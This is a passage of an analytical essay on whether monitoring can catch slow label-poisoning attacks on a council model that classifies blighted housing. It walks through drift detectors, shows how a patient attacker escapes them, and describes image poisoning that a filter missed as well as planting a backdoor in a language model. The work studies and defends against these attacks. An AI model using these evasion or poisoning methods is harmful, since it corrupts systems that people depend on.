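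People who worked with other people's answers showed no such change. They also switched their answers less often, in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for people who disagreed with the network. Part of the network's influence came from its stronger and more regular bias, and part came from how it was labelled. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, the share of sad answers still rose, but only to about 55%.

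In a related task with moving dots, 120 people worked with an accurate, a biased and an erratic algorithm. They believed the accurate one had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from the two. The accurate algorithm also improved people's own judgments. An officer who works for years with a good tool may likewise become a better judge of houses, but will have trouble noticing if the tool later starts to drift.

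Seeing a face for half a second in a laboratory is very different from reviewing a planning file, which an officer can read slowly and discuss with colleagues. Some evidence on more deliberate work comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), in which nine software practitioners graded a language model's output and built automatic checks to match their grades. In the standard task, the model had to pick out well-known names from 100 tweets.

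Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of mistakes, and five reinterpreted their existing criteria to fit the model's output. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. The paper calls this criteria drift and argues that more time would not necessarily end it, because the criteria depended partly on the outputs under review.

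Nine volunteers working for up to 40 minutes each cannot show how common these changes in standards are. Some of the changes were sensible, since people often discover what they want by looking at examples, as teachers do when they adjust their marking schemes while reading students' work. But the two volunteers who relaxed the proper-noun rule did so because the model kept breaking it. An officer who reads 50 drafts in which a drifting tool describes peeling paint as "serious decay" might adjust in the same way and regard it as learning the job.

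### Would experienced officers or an appeal notice?

A planning manager could fairly object that experienced officers, unlike students looking at dots in an experiment, know their district and discuss difficult cases, and that applicants can appeal decisions they think are wrong.

Research on medical staff partly supports this. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 21 medical professionals and 25 novices to pick out abnormal blood cells that can indicate leukaemia. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20% and people received feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, but the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly, so the widening that Levari and colleagues found did not appear. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large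 online study of skin lesions, found only a weak, statistically insignificant widening when people received no feedback.

Expertise therefore seems to reduce shifts in people's judgment but not prevent them. In the blood-cell study, professionals who reviewed more than 1,000 samples a year shifted about as clearly as those who reviewed fewer than 500. They were also all judging cells whose status other specialists had assessed, while officers who judge blight have less of an established standard to rely on.

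The police modeller who worked on the trafficking and accident systems told Veale and colleagues about building another to predict when the force would need staff for missing-person cases. One woman called whenever her child was out after 10pm, then called back half an hour later to say that everything was fine, and the system came to predict that children went missing at ten. An outsider had skewed a public model, apparently without meaning to, and the modeller spotted this and removed her calls by hand. But the misleading reports all came from one person at one time of day and had an obviously silly result. Slightly generous labels from a surveying firm would have none of these features, so a reviewer would be less likely to notice them.

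Some officers are also less deferential than the face experiment suggests. The justice modeller said staff might use a model's output only when it agreed with their own intuition. Helicopter pilots resented a system that told them where to fly, although motorcycle police in the same country were happy to follow its directions. Sceptical officers keep f low, and independent labels from them would limit the drift. But a predictive-policing developer said some precincts gave the job of checking the maps to people who were not quite qualified.

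In some agencies the reviewers also supply the training data. Tax auditors use a model to choose which returns to investigate, and the fraud they find goes into training the next version. One tax official worried that auditors might have reasons to delay reporting a case. A council in this position would rely on the people who write the labels to notice bias in them.

Complaints from the public can reveal a sudden change. When one tax agency introduced a model that refused deductions the agency had wrongly allowed in earlier years, so many people called that the agency built a tool to help its call centre explain the decisions. The model was applying the law correctly, so the complaints showed only that decisions had changed. A slow drift would affect a few people each year, and most of them would have no earlier decision of their own to compare with the new one.

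Appeals are a better check because the person deciding them usually doesn't work with the tool and can judge the case independently. If a council adds the results to its training data or its store of past cases, they also help move the definition back towards the original. But appeals cover only the cases someone contests. In England, applicants can appeal against a refusal but neighbours have no equivalent right to appeal against an approval, so a tool that gradually became too lenient would lead to few appeals.

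An appeal also normally concerns one property. The owners in Norwood could challenge the city's whole concept of a deteriorating area because the city had written down its list of factors. An owner whose house scores 47 under a drifted model has no such list to show a court. The written policy may be reasonable and unchanged for ten years. To prove that the working definition has moved, the owner would need to know how the model scored similar houses back then.

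## What distribution-shift detectors can and cannot catch

A drift detector is software that compares new data with earlier data, called the reference window, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. It applies the same arithmetic to every comparison, so in principle it could catch a slow change that reviewers get used to. The three main families of detectors count a model's errors, compare incoming cases with earlier ones, or add up small deviations over time. Each can miss a definition that changes over time, for different reasons.

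### Counting a model's errors

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), published in 2004, tracks the share of cases that a model gets wrong. If the error rate after i cases is p, its standard error is s = √(p(1 − p)/i), which is roughly how far chance alone would move it. DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. In its usual form, it issues a warning when p + s rises above p_min + 2s_min and declares drift above p_min + 3s_min. If a model got 10% of its first 1,000 cases wrong, its error rate would have to rise to about 12% before DDM declared drift.

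ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent results and splits it in two at different points. If the error rates on the two sides of a split differ by more than a statistical bound, ADWIN declares drift, discards the older results and uses the newer ones as its reference. According to *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026), the number of cases ADWIN needs to detect a change grows with the inverse square of the change's size, so a change half as large takes about four times as many cases.

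Minato and colleagues point out that such monitors assume each true label arrives before the next prediction. True labels never arrive for blight, so a council would have to use the recorded ones. In the invented city, those labels drift along with the model, so the measured error rate falls slightly. DDM reacts only to a rise, so it would never raise an alarm.

Honest labels don't fully solve the problem, because a definition can change without changing the error rate. Suppose a model calls parcels that score below 40 blighted and the rest sound. Officers call 20% of the parcels just above the line blighted and 20% of those just below it sound, so the model is wrong about 20% of each group. The officers then start to use "blighted" a little more freely, calling 30% of the upper group blighted and only 10% of the lower group sound. If the groups are the same size, the model is still wrong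 about 20% of the parcels in the two groups combined.

More generally, when labels near the cut-off are noisy, a small move in the cut-off reduces the model's accuracy very little. If the labels follow the logistic curve from earlier, with k = 0.25 and scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, moving the officers' cut-off by one point raises the model's error rate by only about 0.06 of a percentage point. Retraining on the new labels then removes this added error before the next cycle.

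Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* that no detector relying on labelled data works for every drift, and that the assumed link between drift and a model's loss (a measure of its errors) does not hold. Many of the detectors they tested missed real drift or raised false alarms. They suggested adding detectors that work without labels.

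### Comparing the cases that come in

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time. For rents, it works out what share of flats fell below each possible rent in the reference period and in the new one, then finds the rent at which those shares differ most:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

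Here F(x) is the share of cases at or below x. With 400 flats in each period, D must reach about 9.6 percentage points to count as a difference at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 5% of the time.

Running this test on each feature separately can miss a change in the relationship between features, as Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*. For example, bad roofs might at first be mostly on empty houses and later be mostly on occupied ones. If the total numbers of bad roofs and empty houses stay the same, neither feature's distribution changes.

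Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can compare all the features together. It starts with a similarity score for any two cases, close to 1 if they are nearly identical and close to 0 if they are very different. The squared discrepancy is then

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the new data) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both sets come from the same distribution, cases are about as similar between the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. The software then shuffles the cases between the two sets thousands of times, repeating the calculation each time, to find out how large a result chance could produce.

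Records with many features, such as photographs, are hard to compare directly. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of detecting shifts in such data. The best overall used an already trained classifier to reduce each case to a few numbers and then applied a two-sample test. Another approach, training a model to tell old data from new, helped to describe a shift and judge whether it was harmful. The researchers altered the inputs and the mix of labels, by different amounts and in different shares of the data, so their results offer little evidence about how well these methods detect a change in the labelling rule itself.

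No test on inputs alone can detect a change in P(y|x) that leaves P(x) the same. Suppose the same mix of houses comes up for assessment every month, but officers gradually call more of them blighted. The test is then comparing two samples from the same distribution, so a more sensitive test or a larger sample won't help. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) states that detectors without labels can find only changes in P(x).

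An attacker who supplies cases as well as labels may still leave a trace in the inputs. A surveying firm working for a land buyer might submit an unusual number of borderline houses. But if those houses make up 5% of the new cases, they can widen the true gap that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures by at most 5 percentage points, however unusual they are. A council would need about 1,500 cases in each period, not 400, for a gap of that size to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

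Input tests also raise alarms for harmless drift, such as a rise in applications for flats after a new station opens. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, call this excessive paranoia and warn that false alarms waste labelling effort and make users trust the detector less. Their earlier method, margin density drift detection, counts only the cases where the model is uncertain. In their tests, it performed almost as well as a detector with full labels and gave fewer false alarms than another detector that used no labels.

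This method counts borderline cases without checking their labels. In the invented city, scores are spread evenly, so as many parcels lie within five points of a cut-off of 50 as of a cut-off of 40. The count would therefore stay the same if the cut-off moved from one to the other.

### Adding up small deviations

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is designed for changes that are too small to stand out in any one period. It keeps a running total:

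S(now) = max(0, S(previous) + d − k)

Here d is how far the latest figure lies above its expected value, and k is an allowance that the software subtracts each time. The software raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, h. Ordinary ups and downs tend to cancel out, and subtracting the allowance keeps bringing the total back to zero. If a rise is larger than the allowance and persists, the total grows until it passes the threshold.

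The Page-Hinkley test is a form of CUSUM. Common software sets its expected value to the running average of the data so far. When the test monitors a model's errors, the expected number of cases between a sudden rise in the error rate and an alarm is roughly the threshold divided by the difference between the rise and the allowance. With a threshold of 25 and an allowance of 0.005, a jump of 10 percentage points takes about 260 cases to detect. A rise of 0.06 percentage points is smaller than the allowance, so it doesn't accumulate toward an alarm.

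Drift can also be harder to detect when a model updates continuously. Minato and colleagues applied the Page-Hinkley test to the errors of an adaptive random forest, a collection of decision trees that keeps learning and replaces trees that no longer fit. The test detected none of the drifts in 1,080 simulated financial data streams that each contained one. It detected 932 when applied to an ordinary decision tree that had no means of handling drift. The forest corrected its errors before the test's running total could reach the threshold. In a separate simulation, ordinary learning within the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the lost signal.

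Larger changes were sometimes harder to catch because the forest adapted to them faster. At one setting, a CUSUM caught 92% of the drifts that raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but only 4% of those that raised it by 50. ADWIN was mostly unaffected because it compares averages instead of accumulating a total, and it caught 1,063 of the 1,080 drifts with the same forest. No CUSUM setting that kept false alarms acceptable could reliably catch a sudden rise in the error rate of less than 12 points.

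The forest learned after every case, whereas councils are more likely to retrain in batches, which leaves more time for errors to show up between updates. The 12-point floor is also specific to one simulation. But the steps in a slow attack may be a hundred times smaller than 12 points, so even a council that retrains once a year could have the same problem.

Minato and colleagues recovered the signal by monitoring a forest that did not adapt, but its predictions were less accurate. A council could avoid that loss of accuracy by making decisions with the updated model and using a frozen copy only for monitoring. In the invented city, with f = 0.9, a copy frozen at the original line of 40 would disagree with 1.5% of the recorded labels in the first cycle and 8.2% in the tenth. The updated model's disagreement falls over the same period, so without the frozen copy the council would see a misleading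 improvement instead of a decline.

### Four hundred parcels a month

A council can also monitor the labels directly. Suppose that officers label 400 comparable parcels each month, with about the same mix of roofs, windows and vacancies. Over two years, the share labelled blighted rises from 20% to 60%, in 24 equal steps of about 1.7 percentage points. Input tests would find nothing, because P(x) is stable and the rise reflects a change in P(y|x).

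First, the council compares each month with the one before. At a share of 20%, the standard error of a month's figure is √(0.2 × 0.8/400), or 2 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two months is about 2.9 points. A true change of 1.7 points is small by comparison, so at the 5% level the chance of an alarm is between about 8% and 9% each month, against 5% with no drift. Over two years the council can expect about two alarms, compared with 1.2 if nothing had changed, and that difference is too small to identify drift with any confidence.

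Comparing month 6 with month 0 works much better. The share has risen from 20% to 30%, and the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the rise is about 3.3 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 1,000 comparisons. The improvement comes only from changing the reference, since the officers, labels and attack are the same as before.

A CUSUM can detect the change sooner. The table gives each deviation in units of the monthly standard error, which is 2 points, and uses an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. It shows the expected path, so the actual alarm could come a month or so earlier or later by chance.

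| Month | Share labelled blighted | Deviation from 20% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7% | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 23.3% | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 26.7% | 3.33 | 6.33 |

The total passes 5 in month 4, when the share has risen by less than 7 of an eventual 40 points. If nothing were changing, these settings would produce a false alarm about once in 900 months. If a council set the month-to-month test to the same false-alarm rate, the test would have less than a 1% chance of raising an alarm in any month of the attack.

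The CUSUM also works fairly well with less data. With 40 comparable parcels a month instead of 400, it crosses the threshold in month 8. At that sample size, a single comparison of month 6 with month 0 would give a z of only about 1, which could easily be due to chance.

So the fourth premise, that monitoring raises no alarm, is false for this attack if the council tracks labels on comparable cases against a fixed starting point. The same monitor would take longer to catch the slower drift in the invented city, where the cut-off moves from 40 to 45.6 over five cycles when f = 0.9. If the council checked 400 of the model's answers in each cycle, a CUSUM with the same settings would cross the threshold in the fifth cycle, which means five months with monthly updates or five years with annual ones.

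The calculation assumes that the council knows the original share. If it estimated the 20% from a single month and got 18%, every later month would appear one standard error too high, and the total would reach the threshold in about ten months even without drift. A baseline from two years of records would reduce that error by a factor of nearly five, provided the attack had not already begun. If monitoring started in month 24, the baseline would be 60% and the detector would raise no alarm.

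Someone also has to decide which parcels are comparable, and that judgment can go wrong in the same way as the labels. Comparing parcels by counts of missing tiles or months of vacancy is reasonably safe, but using a general condition score is not if it comes from the same surveyors whose labels are in doubt.

### Fixed and moving references

Detectors that compare each period with the one before are common because they suit sudden changes. *Context-aware Drift Detection for Quality-aware Data-Driven Smart City Digital Twins* (Serfilippi, Bujari and Corradi, 2025) describes one for city sensors. Its example is a traffic counter that normally records 500 vehicles a day and suddenly records none, perhaps because the road has closed. The previous day is a good reference for detecting that change, but in the blight example the previous month is a poor one because it already contains almost all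 of the drift.

A moving reference can still work if the windows are long enough. When drift is steady, making the windows three times as long triples the difference between them and makes each average less noisy. If the council compared the first three months with the next three, the expected difference would be 5 points and z would be about 2.9, giving roughly an 80% chance of an alarm at the 5% level. Because z grows with window length to the power of 1.5, if an attacker moves at half the speed, the council needs windows about 1.6 times as long to keep the same chance of an alarm, and must wait longer for the result.

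Gower-Winter and colleagues note that detecting slow drift requires large windows of data, while detecting fast drift requires small ones. They argue that an alarm only shows that two chosen stretches of data look different, and that in practice it is often impossible to verify that drift took place. A council that tried many window lengths would eventually find one that raised an alarm and another that did not.

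A running average falls between a fixed reference and a moving one. If the CUSUM in the example used the average of all months so far as its expected value, as the Page-Hinkley test often does, the expected value would rise along with the labels, and the alarm would come in month 6 instead of month 4.

Some drifts would escape detection even with unlimited data. Hinder and colleagues (2025) worked out which ones for detectors that compare a recent window with three kinds of reference. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

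| Reference window | Drift it misses in principle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slides along just behind the recent window | A pattern that repeats exactly once per window | With one-year windows, officers who are stricter every winter |
| Fixed at the start | A pattern that repeats once per recent window and has the same average as the reference | The same winter strictness, if the reference year had the same average |
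| Starts at the beginning and keeps growing | Changes confined to the starting period, after which the figures stay at that period's average | A team that changes its standards twice in its first year, then settles at the year's average |

These predictions matched the results of 500 runs of several simulated data streams in every case but one. For example, a fixed reference of 100 data points missed a repeating pattern that a fixed reference of 150 points caught. The proposed remedy is to combine detectors with different windows, so that a drift goes unnoticed only if it escapes all of them.

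A steady rise from 20% to 60% is not in that table. It never repeats or returns to its starting average, so all three schemes would catch it with enough data. The month-to-month test fails in the blight example for lack of statistical power, since 400 parcels are too few to reveal a change of 1.7 points. The council can correct that with longer windows, more cases or a fixed reference, but more data would not help with a pattern that the windows hide.

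The same research found a practical use for these gaps. A water company looking for leaks doesn't want an alarm every weekend, when people use water differently. A detector flagged the weekends when its windows were one day long, but mainly flagged the leak when they were one week long. A planning department could similarly use one-year windows to cancel out seasonal variation.

A fixed reference slowly becomes outdated. Housing standards change legitimately, so a detector that compares everything with 2019 may eventually raise an alarm every month, and staff will be tempted to reset it. Resetting it to the current level after each alarm turns the fixed reference into a moving one. In the blight example, staff who reset the CUSUM this way would see about five alarms over the two years, each for a rise of seven or eight points, and they could explain and accept each one separately.

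### Poisoned data and automatic retraining

Korycki and Krawczyk tested detectors on poisoned data and sorted the attacks into two types. In an instance-based attack, someone adds individual corrupted examples, such as mislabeled cases. These rarely set off an alarm but can stop a model from adapting to a real change. In a concept-based attack, the false examples form a consistent group that looks like a real new pattern, so filters for odd individual cases do not remove them. Such an attack can also set off a false alarm.

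Their tests used 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, each with at least a million cases. For the first type of attack, they gave 5% to 25% of cases a randomly chosen wrong label. For the second, they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 cases each. They compared five existing detectors, including variants of DDM, with their own, a small neural network that learns what normal data look like and reduces the influence of suspicious examples.

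At 5% or 10% wrong labels, the models guided by the existing detectors lost some accuracy but remained usable. At higher levels, many performed close to random guessing. The false patterns did more damage than the wrong labels, although even 100 of them added only 25,000 cases to streams of a million or more. Korycki and Krawczyk's detector ranked first on every stream. Their formula for robustness defines a loss, but they treat higher scores as better, so the accuracy results are the safer guide.

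These attacks differ from drift injection because random wrong labels push in no particular direction, and a burst of 250 cases is short compared with a campaign lasting years. The new detector might even be badly suited to a slow attack. Korycki and Krawczyk expect real drift to become more prominent over time, and attacks to come and go and form a small part of the data. A slow, one-way shift would look like real drift by that description.

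The tests do highlight a problem with retraining in response to an alarm. Many drift detectors are designed to trigger model updates. At the warning stage, the software starts saving recent cases and training a replacement model on them, and it switches to the replacement once it confirms the drift. If those cases carry an attacker's labels, a correct detection makes the system adopt the attacker's definition faster than it otherwise would.

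Developers have good reasons to retrain often, even without a detector. Gower-Winter and colleagues found that conventional models, some of them retrained at regular intervals, often did better than models that responded to drift alarms. But the researchers measured success by agreement with the labels in each stream, which is useful only if those labels are right. For blight, an alarm should therefore go to a person, and the model should not update until that person has reviewed the cases that triggered it.

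### Checking concepts through a second model

A different approach is to check each example for a mismatch between its content and its label. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents ConceptLens, a tool that examines images and their captions using a separate model already trained to connect pictures with words. This model turns both into representations, lists of numbers that capture their meaning. ConceptLens measures how closely the picture and caption match, how confidently the model can predict a missing word in the caption from the picture, and which part of the picture the model associates with each word. It flags examples whose measurements are far from those of normal data.

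Chang and colleagues tested ConceptLens on two attacks against an image generator, using 500 pictures related to dogs. One attack changed captions so that a picture of a dog carried the word "cat". The other, Nightshade, subtly changed the pixels so that the generator treated dogs as cats. ConceptLens caught every poisoned example in both attacks and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of normal ones. A common alternative, which scores only how well a picture matches its caption, caught 77% and 89% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 19% of normal ones. At those rates, a set of 2,000 normal photographs would produce about eight false flags with ConceptLens and 380 with the alternative.

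ConceptLens failed on a subtler kind of poisoning that is closer to drift injection. Suppose a training picture shows a bottle of cola with a particular brand's logo, and the caption reads "a bottle of cola". The caption is accurate, so there is no mismatch to find. But enough such pictures can train a generator to add that logo whenever someone asks for cola. The researchers' attack of this kind, using Pepsi, worked well, and ConceptLens could not filter out the examples beforehand. They concluded that no effective defence yet exists.

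A photograph of a shabby but sound house labelled "blighted" poses the same difficulty, because a reasonable officer might choose that label and a second model would probably rate it as plausible. The tool might catch the label "newly renovated" on the same photograph, but most officers would catch that too.

Chang and colleagues also distinguish what they call concept shift from concept drift. ConceptLens compares suspicious examples with normal ones and does not track how a definition changes over time. A council could in principle record ConceptLens's measurements every year and run a CUSUM on them, but nobody appears to have tested this on a contested concept. The second model's earlier training would also affect how it represents blight, so it could not serve as a neutral reference.

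For a system that classes houses as blighted, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Catches | Misses | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-rate monitors (DDM, ADWIN) | Changes that make a model disagree more often with its labels | Drift that affects the labels and the model together; moves that leave the error rate almost unchanged | Prompt labels from a source the attacker can't influence; preferably a frozen copy of the model |
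| Two-sample tests on inputs (Kolmogorov-Smirnov, MMD) | A changed mix of cases, including some large batches of unusual submissions | Any change confined to P(y\|x) | Enough cases in each period, but no labels |
| Month-to-month comparison of label shares | Sudden changes in how officers or the model label similar houses | Slow drift, unless the windows are long | Comparable cases |
| Cumulative sums on label shares (CUSUM, Page-Hinkley) | Small changes that persist in one direction | Drift that began before the baseline, or that staff accept by resetting it | Comparable cases and a reliable, fixed baseline |
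| Checks through a second model (ConceptLens) | Labels that clearly contradict the picture | Slanted labels that are still plausible | A suitable pretrained model and a set of trusted examples |

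## Telling an attack from legitimate change

A council that compares new labels with a fixed baseline may detect a slow attack within months. But the comparison only shows that officers now label more houses "blighted" than before, so someone still has to find out why. The fifth premise is that an attack can continue after this point because staff mistake it for an ordinary change in policy or in the neighbourhood.

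### Two explanations for the same records

In the earlier example, the share of comparable parcels labelled blighted rose from 20% to 60% over two years. Officers may have gradually taken a stricter view of housing conditions after a series of fires, or a land buyer may have been paying the surveying firm that supplied the labels. Both explanations could produce exactly the same records. A drift detector uses only those records, so it would give the same result in either case, however sensitive it was.

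Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds of an attack after seeing the data = odds before × P(data | attack) / P(data | honest change)

If an attack and an honest change are equally likely to produce the data, the fraction equals 1 and the data don't change the odds of an attack. Clumsy attacks leave traces, as when spammers flooded Google with false reports. But the better an attacker imitates honest change, the closer the fraction gets to 1.

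Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish adversarial drift from noise by the presence of a malicious party, which is not a property of the data. They also point out that an attacker can inject false drift during real drift. Suppose a council raises its cut-off for blight from 40 to 45, and biased labels push the model's cut-off further, to 50. Staff looking for an explanation would find the new policy, which would account for only half of the shift.

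One possible sign of an attack is drift that depends on the model in use, because attackers respond to that model. Sethi and Kantardzic make this point about attackers who disguise their inputs, and note that most detectors assume drift is independent of the model. Someone who slants labels only as far as the current model makes plausible would similarly produce labels that follow the model's cut-off as it moves. But honest officers who defer to the tool would produce the same pattern, so in planning it is weak evidence of an attack.

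### How often public data shift on their own

If the data can't show whether a change is an attack, the judgement depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand, and ordinary change is very common. *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (Bo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines why standard methods for making predictions fairer often fail on government data. In its public data on Bristol's wards, the areas that elect the city's councillors, 57.63% of the features shifted significantly at the 5% level between 2016 and 2022, compared with the roughly 5% that chance alone would flag.

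The share of pupils eligible for free school meals had been falling but began to rise in 2018, the year the government revised the eligibility criteria. Bo and colleagues assume the two are connected but did not test this. Recorded crime fell sharply during the Covid lockdowns. Bo and colleagues note that a policy change tends to alter a trend, while an emergency usually produces a few unusual years before the figures return to normal.

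Most of these shifts are probably input drift, but free school meals may be an exception. Analysts often use eligibility as a sign of poverty, so if a model learned what "in need" means from these records, its definition would have changed after 2018. That would be concept drift caused by legitimate government policy.

The shifts did not necessarily harm accuracy. One model, trained on data from 2016 to 2021, explained 94% of the variation in crime rates in 2022, although a simpler one failed completely. The study covers one city and models built for research, so the 57.63% figure may not apply elsewhere. Still, a council that investigated every significant shift in data like these would have to investigate more than half of its features. Its staff would soon expect a harmless explanation, which would help an attacker.

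### The agencies' rule of thumb

In May 2025, six security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on protecting the data behind AI systems. According to CPO Magazine's *CISA, NSA, FBI Issue New Guidelines on AI Data Security*, the guidance includes a rule for distinguishing natural drift from poisoning, which is that drift reduces accuracy slowly while an attack causes problems to appear in sharp spikes.

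The original text, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), is more cautious. It says that when change is slow, "it is more likely that the model is experiencing data drift", and that an abrupt and dramatic change makes an attack more likely. This rule depends on the text's assumption that attackers often want to change a model's performance quickly and by a large amount.

To illustrate what follows from that assumption with invented numbers, suppose public bodies notice 1,000 shifts, of which 990 are natural and 10 are attacks, and four-fifths of the natural ones are gradual.

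| | Gradual shifts | Abrupt shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | 792 | 198 |
| Attacks, if most attackers are in a hurry | 1 | 9 |
| Attacks, if most attackers are patient | 9 | 1 |

If most attackers are in a hurry, 4.3% of abrupt shifts are attacks, compared with 0.13% of gradual ones. The rule then helps investigators decide what to check first, although most abrupt shifts are still harmless. If most attackers are patient, 1.1% of gradual shifts are attacks, compared with only 0.5% of abrupt ones, so the rule gives priority to the shifts that are less likely to be attacks. Since the guidance is public, an attacker can read it and choose to go slowly.

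The rule works best against attackers who gain from speed or have only brief access. The agencies wrote mainly for defence contractors, federal bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, which have good reason to fear sudden sabotage. The rule works less well against an attacker with no need to hurry, such as a land buyer who expects to assemble a site over ten years.

The rule has exceptions even without an attacker. The guidance itself lists a data source switching from miles to kilometres among the causes of natural drift, and that change would be abrupt and dramatic. Crime also fell abruptly during lockdown.

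A wrong diagnosis matters because natural drift and poisoning call for opposite responses. The guidance recommends regularly retraining on the latest data to address natural drift, but doing so after poisoning would only help the attacker. The guidance also warns that edits which look valid to human reviewers are harder to defend against.

### What other evidence adds

Outside the cases and labels, a council's most useful information is probably provenance, the record of who supplied each example and when. The agencies recommend keeping this record in a signed log where people can add entries but can't change existing ones unnoticed. The council could then check whether every supplier's labels had shifted or only one firm's.

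A difference between suppliers might still have an innocent explanation, such as the firm covering the poorest district or its surveyors having had better training. The council could test the first explanation by having several suppliers survey the same houses. It should also check whose assessments changed first, because honest officers who follow the tool will eventually change theirs too. However, provenance can't establish anyone's motive. Similarly, according to the guidance, content credentials (secure records of a file's origin and edits) do not show whether the content is true.

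Timing can support or undermine an innocent explanation. A new housing standard is a plausible cause if labels changed shortly after councillors adopted it, but not if the change began a year earlier, unless officers were already working from a draft. Coordination is a weaker sign of an attack, since neighbours with the same leaking roof may well copy each other's letters. Knowing who benefits is also of limited use on its own, because almost any change in the meaning of "blighted" benefits somebody.

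These clues are more useful together. Suppose investigators start with a 1% chance that a shift is an attack, or odds of 1 to 99. They find that only one firm's labels have moved, which they judge eight times as likely under an attack as under honest change. They then learn that the firm also works for a company buying land in the affected streets, which they judge five times as likely under an attack. If the two clues are independent, the odds become 40 to 99, or about 29%. That would justify requesting the firm's contracts and payment records, but not accusing it.

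So the fifth premise holds for a council that keeps only cases and labels, because it has no other records to check a believable story against. The premise is much weaker for a council that also records suppliers and compares their work.

### Four hard cases

People who have all the facts may still disagree about what counts as an attack. Three questions help to separate attacks from legitimate changes. Did anyone deceive the council? Did the people responsible have standing, meaning an accepted claim to influence the concept? Did the change go through a recognised procedure?

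| Case | Deception | Standing | Recognised procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents openly coordinate truthful reports | No | Yes, they live with the results | Only for reporting problems |
| A developer secretly pays labellers | Yes | To argue for a definition, but not to write labels | No |
| Officers' practice softens over years | No | To apply the definition, but not to change it | No |
| A vendor's update moves the cut-off | Usually not | No | Only if the contract provides for it |

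Suppose a tenants' association asks its members to report every broken boiler, and says publicly that it wants the council's model to take heating more seriously. The reports are true and the campaign is open, so calling this an attack would be unreasonable. Mushkani argues that cities should document and govern residents' disagreement about streets, not treat it as noise in the labels, and a council that filtered out these reports as suspicious would be treating disagreement as noise. But the council set up the reporting service to find faulty boilers, not to decide what blight means. If the campaign moves the model's cut-off, the definition of blight has changed without anyone approving it. The campaign would also become deceptive if the association invented tenants, as the people behind the fake net neutrality comments invented members of the public.

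The developer's case is the clearest. A reasonable officer may have chosen the same labels, but the secret payment still makes them corrupt. An auditor might find nothing wrong in the labels alone but could find the payment in a bank statement. The developer could have argued openly for a wider definition of blight, and councillors could have considered the argument knowing who was making it.

The officers have done nothing dishonest. Perhaps, over eight years, they have come to pass shabby houses that they would once have labelled blighted, and the cut-off has fallen from 40 to 34. They may be right to do so, if they have learned from experience that such houses rarely get worse. But they have authority to apply the council's definition to particular houses, not to replace it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that the overall pattern of many decisions can cause a loss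 of legitimacy even when no single decision is at fault. Its main examples come from content moderation, but the reasoning applies well to these officers.

Standards in planning offices softened long before the offices had AI, usually without anyone measuring the change. Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Ads*, note that many public bodies already learn informally from their past decisions, and suggest that formal systems can make errors easier to find and correct. A model trained on planning officers' labels might be the first thing to reveal that their standard had moved, but it could also preserve the softer standard after those officers had left. Henderson and colleagues list corrupted labels and feedback loops among the problems that researchers need to solve before learning systems suit public agencies.

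In the vendor's case, the company replaces its underlying model one weekend, and on Monday the tool treats 43 as the cut-off instead of 40. Under the agencies' rule, a change this abrupt would suggest an attack, although the vendor may not know it happened. A software maintenance contract does not give the vendor authority to decide which houses are blighted. If the vendor discovered the change and kept quiet to protect a contract renewal, it would also be acting deceptively.

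Only the developer's scheme is clearly an attack, but all four changes could affect homeowners in the same way, and none went through a procedure for changing the definition. A council can therefore restore the old cut-off without proving bad intent, though it needs that proof before it ends a contract for corruption or calls the police.

### How small a group can move a model

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) models the kind of action the tenants' association is taking. In the model, a group makes up a share α of the people whose data a company learns from. The members agree on a way to change their own data, and the company trains on the mixture of changed and unchanged data. The critical mass is the smallest α with which the group can reach a chosen level of success.

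One possible goal is to plant a signal, which means teaching the model to give a chosen label to any case with a certain feature. Two quantities determine how hard this is. The first, ξ, is the share of ordinary data that already has the feature. The second, Δ, is the largest lead that a rival label has over the group's label in ordinary data with that feature. If members can change both features and labels, and the model fits its data as well as possible, the success rate S is at least

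S(α) ≥ 1 − Δξ(1 − α)/α

In the worst case, Δ = 1, ordinary data with the feature never carry the group's label. If the feature appears in 0.1% of ordinary data, the formula guarantees 90% success to a group that makes up about 1% of the population, but if it appears in 10%, the group must make up half. Small groups therefore do best with rare features, for the same reason that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor in a large language model.

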